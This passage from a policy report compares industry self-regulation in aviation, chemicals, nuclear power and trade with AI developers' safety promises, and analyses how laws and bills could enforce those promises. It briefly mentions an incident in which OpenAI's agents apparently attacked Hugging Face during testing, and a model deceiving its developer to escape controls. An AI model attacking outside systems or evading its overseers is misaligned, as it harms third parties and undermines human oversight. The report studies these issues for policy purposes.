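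The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, documents four instances in which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA failed to represent its interests. In 2013 one agreed to play down MCAS's novelty because Boeing feared that calling it a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training. Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the two crashes.

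Some of this was within the rules, which is perhaps the most worrying finding for anyone designing such a system, because employees could comply with their duties and still leave the regulator unaware of the main danger. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

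Pressure from managers may explain some of the silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. However, FAA managers also overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request several times, which ending the delegation would not have fixed.

Delegation has a better record than this episode suggests. US airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while manufacturers did much of the certification. Delegation seems to have worked well for familiar parts and badly for a new system whose importance the manufacturer had a reason to play down.

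#### What the reform changed

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, but under tighter rules. According to the House Transportation Committee's summary, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), the FAA must now approve each new member of a design unit. Supervisors who harass or threaten a member face a civil penalty, and neither Boeing nor the FAA may stop members and FAA staff from talking to each other. The FAA can't delegate approval of a new and critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. A manufacturer that hides safety-critical information can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small for a company of Boeing's size.

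The law also required a panel of experts to review Boeing. Their 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing had reorganized its unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the company could still punish a member through pay, or through the ranking it uses to decide whom to lay off first. Weeks before the experts reported, a panel had blown off the side of a 737 MAX in flight. In October, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight limited its ability to find and resolve problems in Boeing's production, and that the FAA still struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure.

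The FAA had meanwhile taken back one of the delegated tasks, which was issuing the final certificate that each finished aircraft needs before it can fly. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, both found that production quality was comparable, so the FAA (2026) gave the whole task back to Boeing from July 20.

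The alternating weeks are a good way to test a private inspector, because the regulator does the same job on the same product and compares the results. But Boeing knew it was being compared, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. The trial also covered only the inspection of finished aircraft, whereas the MAX's problems arose in the approval of its design. CAISI could run a similar comparison by repeating a sample of a developer's own safety tests, if the developer allowed it.

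The FAA has far more power over Boeing than governments have over frontier AI developers. Boeing can't sell an airliner without the FAA's approval, and the FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country, whereas no government can withdraw a model whose weights are public. Boeing's delegated unit failed despite that power, so the case is a warning about relying on developers over whom governments have less.

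### Chemicals

The American chemical industry's trade association began Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. No government had asked for the program, but public opinion of the industry was collapsing and companies feared stricter regulation. The association made participation a condition of membership. Existing environmental law still applied, so Responsible Care was at most a substitute for additional regulation.

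The requirements of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, resembled many AI pledges. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes six codes that contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste continually, which it could do by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the industry association, and no outsider had to check them. The association had expelled no one for failing to meet the requirements, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

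#### Did members pollute less?

In their 2000 study, King and Lenox set out two competing predictions. Peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good practices might improve members' behavior even without penalties. Or companies might join for the reputation and do little, using the program as a "smoke screen" that made it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox described a sample of 1,500 companies, adjusted for plant size and product type. Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. This could be because companies with harder problems were more likely to join. A second calculation addressed this by looking at plants whose owners joined or left. It showed no statistically significant effect in either direction, but was imprecise because few plants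 changed status.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the kind of company that joined. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For each plant, they predicted whether its owner would join from the circumstances of the owner's other plants. For example, if political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. But that pressure has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana get cleaner when such pressures lead their owners to join, the program probably caused the improvement.

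Membership in the program raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% on average compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

The exact figure should be treated with some caution. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no average effect on pollution in most of its calculations and an increase of 7–9% in several. The method also assumes that a firm doesn't transfer cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow used in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, the comparison would be inaccurate, although that should make the program look better. Together, both versions and the study by King and Lenox provide fairly strong evidence that the program didn't reduce pollution, and weaker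 evidence that it increased pollution.

#### Accidents and audits

The same program seems to have done much better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied work-related accidents that killed someone or sent at least three people to the hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, a voluntary code can help companies do what is already in their interest but does little to protect anyone else.

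The association introduced outside certification after 2002, so these studies mostly describe an earlier form of the program. Economists have since examined whether the audits improved pollution and accident records, but their evidence is inconclusive. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison group, that decline is weak evidence of what the audits achieved.

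Researchers discovered the program's failure only because federal law had required plants to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. The program's self-assessments would not have revealed it. Nobody publishes comparable figures on attempted misuse of AI models or failures of their safeguards, so a similar failure among AI developers could go unnoticed for years.

AI developers have better prospects in one respect, because only a handful are at the frontier. Each is easier to watch and has more to lose if the public turns against the whole industry. The chemical association had about 180 members, and a small one could ignore the code while still benefiting from the industry's improved reputation.

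### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses the plants, writes the binding rules and keeps its own inspectors at each site.

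About every two years, a team from INPO spends roughly two weeks at a nuclear plant. Many of the inspectors are engineers and operators from other utilities, so they know what good work looks like and where people hide problems. They read records and watch staff at work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a low grade is embarrassing. Unlike FINRA, INPO can't fine anybody.

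#### Why did it work?

The average American reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. Plants also went from producing under 60% of their potential output to about 90%. No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. INPO probably helped, but the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and plants had commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns. All the utilities joined INPO at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

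One explanation is that the companies depended on one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident at any plant might have ended nuclear power across the country. Utilities also had little reason to hide good methods, since most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

Peer pressure still depended on the regulator's backing. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left. King and Lenox note that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO's criticism carries more weight because plant managers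 know the NRC might see it.

Insurance gives the companies another reason to care about safety. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades, so a bad inspection can cost a company money. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires all the operators to help pay for a serious accident at any plant once that plant's ordinary insurance runs out. Each operator's share is currently capped at about $160 million per reactor, so a company with four reactors could owe more than $600 million for an accident at another company's plant.

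Shared liability can't explain INPO's early years, however, because Congress set each reactor's share at only $5 million until 1988. Fear of a second Three Mile Island explains that period better.

#### The price of secrecy

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly. A public interest group asked the NRC for copies, and in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency could withhold them because INPO had provided them voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish them. People who live near a plant can read the NRC's findings but not INPO's, which may be franker.

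Private inspection can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant for years while the damage grew.

AI developers lack most of the conditions that made INPO possible. They compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival company would see the secrets that give a developer its lead. No law makes one developer pay for another's disaster, and no American regulator has the standing power to stop a developer from operating until it fixes its safety problems. Developers do share a reputation, but it isn't clear that they believe a disaster at one would hurt them all. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's competitors could hope to gain customers as well as fear new regulation.

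### Trade

In the other four industries, companies promised or carried out safety work. Under a voluntary export restraint, exporters promised to sell less abroad, usually because the importing country was threatening tariffs or quotas. This is the clearest case of companies making a promise so that a government would not need to make a rule.

In the late 1960s, Japanese and European steelmakers sent letters to the US State Department saying they intended to limit their shipments to the United States, on terms American officials had negotiated. A consumer group sued, arguing that the administration had bypassed the procedures Congress required for limiting imports, which included public hearings. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group in 1974 because the letters weren't binding and so didn't legally count as import limits. The administration got most of the effect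 of a quota without holding hearings, much as a government today can get an AI developer to delay a release through a pledge. The steelmakers still risked antitrust liability, and Congress had to pass an exemption for them.

Companies often kept these promises because it was profitable. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. Suppose Japanese carmakers had been selling 2 million cars a year at a profit of $500 each, or $1 billion in total. If the limit made their cars scarce enough to raise the price by $800, they would earn $1,300 on each of 1.68 million cars, or nearly $2.2 billion. Their profit would more than double at American buyers' expense, and American carmakers could raise their prices too.

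For the same reason, it would be weak evidence of public spirit if leading AI developers all kept an agreement to slow down.

#### When is a voluntary limit really the government's?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, generally forbade governments to restrict exports except through taxes. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that Japanese chipmakers would stop selling semiconductors at very low prices, both in the United States and in other countries. The European Community, whose manufacturers now had to pay more for chips, complained under GATT.

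Japan replied that no law banned cheap exports and that companies raised their prices because they wanted to. The GATT panel rejected this in 1988. Article XI of the agreement covers "measures", a broader word than "laws", so a request could count. The panel treated a voluntary limit as a government restriction if it met two conditions:

1. The companies had enough reason, through incentives or the fear of consequences, to do as the government wished.
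2. The limit depended essentially on what the government did.

Both applied. Japan's trade ministry had asked companies not to export below cost, required them to report their prices, monitored them closely, and published forecasts that suggested how much to produce. The panel concluded that the system differed from a compulsory one only in form.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 would probably count as a government measure under this test, because the company had reason to fear refusing and officials reportedly approved each customer. A foreign company without access still couldn't bring a claim under these rules, because only governments can. A government's claim could also fail, because GATT covers goods, a hosted model is probably a service, and there is an exception for national security. But the two conditions are a sensible way to decide when a government should have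 to defend a "voluntary" AI arrangement as its own.

#### Why Article 11 covers private measures

When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they agreed to stop seeking or using voluntary export restraints (Agreement on Safeguards, Article 11). If a sudden rise in imports seriously harms a domestic industry, the government can impose a temporary "safeguard" instead. It must first investigate publicly and show the harm, and the safeguard must normally treat all foreign suppliers alike.

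A government could have escaped these conditions by asking its industry to strike a private deal with foreign competitors. Article 11 therefore also says that governments "shall not encourage or support" equivalent measures by companies. It leaves the private deal itself to competition law, because the WTO's rules bind only governments. Encouragement is also hard to prove when it is made by phone, and the clause has rarely come up in disputes. Still, the negotiators had decades of experience with voluntary restraints and concluded that banning official ones would achieve little if private ones could replace them.

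The parallel with AI is limited because trade rules treat the restriction itself as the harm, whereas holding back a dangerous model may benefit everyone. Also, no treaty requires governments to regulate AI by law rather than by pledge. But agreements on AI could affect outsiders, as the chip agreement between the United States and Japan did when it raised prices for European buyers who had no part in it.

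### Conditions that may matter

Five cases are too few to test anything, particularly as these are well known because they went unusually well or badly. They do suggest some hypotheses about when a government can safely rely on companies:

1. **Outsiders can measure the result without the company's help.** Port inspections and compulsory pollution data exposed failures that certificates and self-assessments had concealed. INPO is a partial exception because its reports are secret, but the NRC could always inspect for itself.
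2. **A public body can stop the activity and understands it well enough to know when to.** The NRC had both the power and the knowledge at Peach Bottom. The FAA had the power to reject MCAS but didn't understand it.
3. **The inspector's income and career don't depend on the company under inspection.** Boeing's unit members had the worst position in this respect. Classification societies are somewhat better off because they have many clients, and INPO's visiting inspectors go home to a different employer.
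4. **Companies suffer when one of them fails.** This fits nuclear power well. It fits the chemical industry less well, since Bhopal damaged every company's reputation and members still didn't cut pollution faster than others.
5. **The task is routine.** Private inspectors do best when they compare a familiar product with a settled standard, and worst when they have to recognize a new kind of danger.
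6. **Keeping the promise is in the company's own interest.** This would explain why Responsible Care did more for accidents than for pollution, and why carmakers kept to export limits that raised their profits.

The cases can't show which of these matters most. American nuclear power had nearly all of them at once, so removing any one might have made little difference or ruined the system. The fifth is the most troubling for frontier AI, because a new model is tested largely to find abilities that no earlier model had.

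## What could make a developer's promise enforceable?

The promises that companies in other industries kept were mostly ones that were profitable to keep or backed by a strong regulator. A developer's promise to delay a valuable model is usually neither. American law lets governments and some private parties act against false statements and broken contracts, but it seldom forces a developer to do what it promised. California and the European Union go further by holding developers to safety plans that the developers write themselves. California's maximum penalty is tiny compared with the profit at stake, but the EU's could be large enough to affect a developer's decision.

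### When does it pay to keep a promise?

A developer that cares only about money will keep a promise if

p × (S + R) > G

where G is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, S is the sanction, and R is the business the developer would lose through a damaged reputation.

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a finished model for 30 days while a government tests it, and the delay costs the developer $200 million. If the government detects half of all breaches and getting caught wouldn't damage the developer's reputation, the sanction must exceed $400 million to deter a breach. If getting caught would also cost the developer $100 million in lost business, a sanction above $300 million is enough. With a 90% detection rate, the sanction only has to exceed about $222 million, even without any loss of reputation.

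An early public release would be obvious, but a developer could also break its promise by quietly giving the model to favored customers. That is much harder to detect, so a 50% chance of detection may not be too pessimistic.

The developer may also have a rival that has made the same promise. If both wait, each loses only $50 million, because sales are delayed but neither loses customers. If only one waits, it loses $200 million, because it must cut prices to win customers back, and the other gains $50 million. The fine for a breach is $300 million, or $150 million on average at a 50% chance of detection. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing immediately and paying no fine.

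| | The rival waits | The rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| The developer waits | −50 | −200 |
| The developer releases early | 50 − 150 = −100 | 0 − 150 = −150 |

In this example, if the fine is between $200 million and $400 million, a developer does best to wait if its rival waits and to release early if its rival releases early. The fine therefore works only while each company trusts the other to wait. A foreign developer that the law doesn't reach can upset the arrangement as easily as a domestic one that breaks it. OpenAI's safety framework reflects this problem. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

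Developers sometimes accept delays without the threat of a fine. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, by at least six weeks according to a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This is some evidence that profit isn't the company's only motive. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time.

### What can existing law reach?

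#### False statements

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises, but it generally can't fine a company for a first offense. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and obtained an order but no fine. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. A developer that broke a pledge might therefore face an order but no fine the first time. The commission would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is difficult if the company promised only to "work toward" a goal.

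State law can be tougher. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, and courts can count hundreds of thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an amount that would begin to matter even to a frontier developer.

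Private plaintiffs have a harder time. In 2002 California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about factory conditions, even though the statements weren't conventional advertisements. Two years later, voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. Plaintiffs who win can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits are using California's unfair business practice laws in a much more ambitious case. On November 12, 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

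The nonprofits may be able to show that they have lost money, because California's highest court held in 2023 that an organization can sue if it diverted staff time to counter an unfair practice. Persuading a judge to halt much of an industry will be far harder, and California courts can decline cases that would require them to make complex economic policy. The suit also doesn't try to hold the developers to a promise. A case about a single false safety claim would probably be more likely to succeed but achieve much less.

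#### Contracts and procurement

A government could write the 30-day delay into a binding contract, which CAISI's current agreements are not. But American courts might not enforce the heavy penalties in Astria's imaginary secret contract. They uphold a sum fixed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not if it is meant to punish. The government would struggle to show that an early release had cost it $400 million. It could instead ask a judge to stop the release, if it learned of the plan in time.

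The public usually can't enforce such a contract if the government chooses not to. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let public clinics and hospitals sue drug companies for breaking pricing agreements with the federal government, even though the agreements existed for their benefit.

Government purchasing gives officials more leverage. An agency can refuse to buy from a developer that won't accept its terms, and the False Claims Act punishes contractors that lie about meeting them. The government can recover three times its losses, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive up to 30% of the money. Unlike fines alone, that reward helps the government detect violations. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity.

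Government contracts can enforce a promise only if the developer needs the business. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if getting caught would cost a developer the full amount, a 50% chance of detection would make its expected loss $100 million, half of what it would gain by breaking its promise. Officials can also use contracts to pressure developers into weakening safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

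#### Liability and export controls

People injured by a model can sue its developer for negligence, and a broken safety promise could help them show that the developer was careless. Such lawsuits can cover risks that no official anticipated. But they require an injury and proof of its cause, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million of it. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference.

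Export controls are the fastest way to enforce a developer's promise, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. But the legal basis for using them was doubtful, and officials didn't have to show that Anthropic had broken any promise.

### Laws that hold developers to their own plans

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators moved in this direction partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that put more emphasis on liability and that the governor vetoed in 2024.

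#### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. If a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers 30 days, breaking that promise violates state law. The developer also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025).

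The law makes a company's promises binding but doesn't require it to promise very much. A developer that regrets the 30-day commitment can delete it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law could also encourage vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. The publication requirement somewhat discourages companies from weakening their frameworks, since they have to do so in public.

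In an early dispute over SB 53, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since then.

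New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar thresholds and duties, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated a version without that prohibition and with penalties a tenth as large. Tam reports that annual independent audits will begin in Illinois in 2028.

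These laws define reportable incidents narrowly. California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. It is therefore uncertain whether they would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which is not known to have injured anyone.

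#### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they promise anything. The July 2025 code of practice explains one way to meet them. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer of a model with systemic risk to adopt a safety framework, report to the Commission's AI Office on the model by the time it goes on the market, and usually bring in independent evaluators.

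Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act.

The Commission concentrates on whether signatories are following the code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but can expect more questions about how it meets them. A company that drops the code therefore still has those duties, which is a major difference from dropping an American pledge.

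Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and it can fine a developer simply for refusing access. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission appears not to have fined any developer under these rules. That is weak evidence of whether it will, because it gave signatories a year to adjust and has had its full powers for only four months. Developers also have until August 2027 to ensure that models on the market before August 2025 comply.

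### The federal bills

Congress had three major frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
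| Stage | Introduced in July, revised in November | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who examines models or developers | Licensed private organizations | Independent private organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
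| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Conditions for approval | Set by the government |

FRONTIER's original text is the most useful guide to how such a law might work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its strictest duties apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a softer version before the government sees it.

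Under the same text, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including a loss of control that harms nobody. About every three months, large developers must also send a summary of the risks from internal use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models based on their training compute but doesn't list compute among the facts a developer must report or publish. A developer could therefore avoid coverage by undercounting compute, much as it could in California.

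The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Federal officials could not use any other power against a model on those grounds, although they might still invoke export controls by citing a different danger.

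SAFE, which goes furthest, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or require human oversight of AI research. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would have until July 2028. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

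All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. FRONTIER originally would have blocked new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports, and was aimed at laws like SB 53 and RAISE. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had argued that the bill's June forerunner was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Trahan's November revision would make federal law a minimum instead, but no bill text had followed by November 26 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would still override state laws.

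Democrats will have majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. SAFE is the only one of the bills with a Republican sponsor, and it has just one.

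#### Would the penalties be large enough?

None of these laws or bills contains exactly the 30-day duty in the example. But suppose each did, and a developer gained $200 million by breaking it for all 30 days, which a court treated as a single continuing violation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill on emergency shutdowns, is included for comparison.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Total for 30 days | Average cost if the government detects half of breaches |
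|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| FRONTIER, July text, ordinary duties | $1 million a day | $30 million | $15 million |
| FRONTIER, July text, emergency orders | $10 million a day | $300 million | $150 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | $20 million a day | $600 million | $300 million |
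| EU AI Act, developer with $20 billion in revenue | 3% of revenue | $600 million | $300 million |

Only the last two figures exceed the gain. The figure for FRONTIER's emergency orders is probably too low, because the department would almost certainly notice if a developer kept selling a model after being ordered to take it offline. The developer would then expect to pay the full $300 million, which is more than the gain. A willful violation would also be a crime, and executives may fear prosecution more than a fine that shareholders pay.

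The state penalties are so small that they can hardly deter a profitable breach by themselves. They may still matter if a violation leads to damaging publicity, a shareholder suit or an injunction. Taking a model off the market can also cost a developer more than a fine. If a 30-day delay costs $200 million, a 90-day suspension would cost around $600 million. FRONTIER would allow suspensions only in emergencies, so a developer that merely cheated on its tests wouldn't face one.

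### The case against binding rules

One objection is that legislation can't keep up with the technology, as the AI Kill Switch Act illustrates. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

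Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, argues that "freezing" rules in place won't work and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. FRONTIER's original text follows this approach and requires officials to review the minimum rules for frameworks every year. But it lets officials only raise its compute threshold above 10^26 operations, not lower it. Anthropic's chief science officer has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. This is a better argument for letting officials lower the threshold too than for having no law.

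The burden on small firms is a weaker objection to these bills. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in computing power, so few companies that reach the threshold are small. FRONTIER's original text requires audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Its June forerunner exempted every developer with less than $50 million in annual revenue, but the July text requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents. Those requirements seem reasonable for a startup whose model could cause a catastrophe.

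Weak agencies are a more serious problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on a blueprint for federal regulation, warns that a requirement to pass tests before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If an understaffed office has to approve every model, it will either delay safe ones or approve dangerous ones. The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors. By that argument, SAFE has the better design, provided Congress pays for the evaluators.

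FRONTIER's July text set up its new regulator poorly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the commerce secretary could appoint the under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation, and that the bill never mentions CAISI, which already has staff who can test models. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Its forerunner had protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Leaving that protection out is a mistake, because a regulator with few inspectors depends heavily on insiders to detect breaches.

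The last objection is that companies will say less to officials who can punish them. Legislators have tried two answers. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Young and Cantwell, keeps CAISI voluntary, gives it no new enforcement power and protects whatever companies mark as confidential. FRONTIER includes penalties but exempts verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk. Both approaches might encourage candor, but they would keep some of the most informative evidence from the public.

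Aviation suggests a narrower protection. Since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation that they promptly reported to NASA, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer who reports an unexpected failure, but not a company that knowingly releases a model before its tests are finished.
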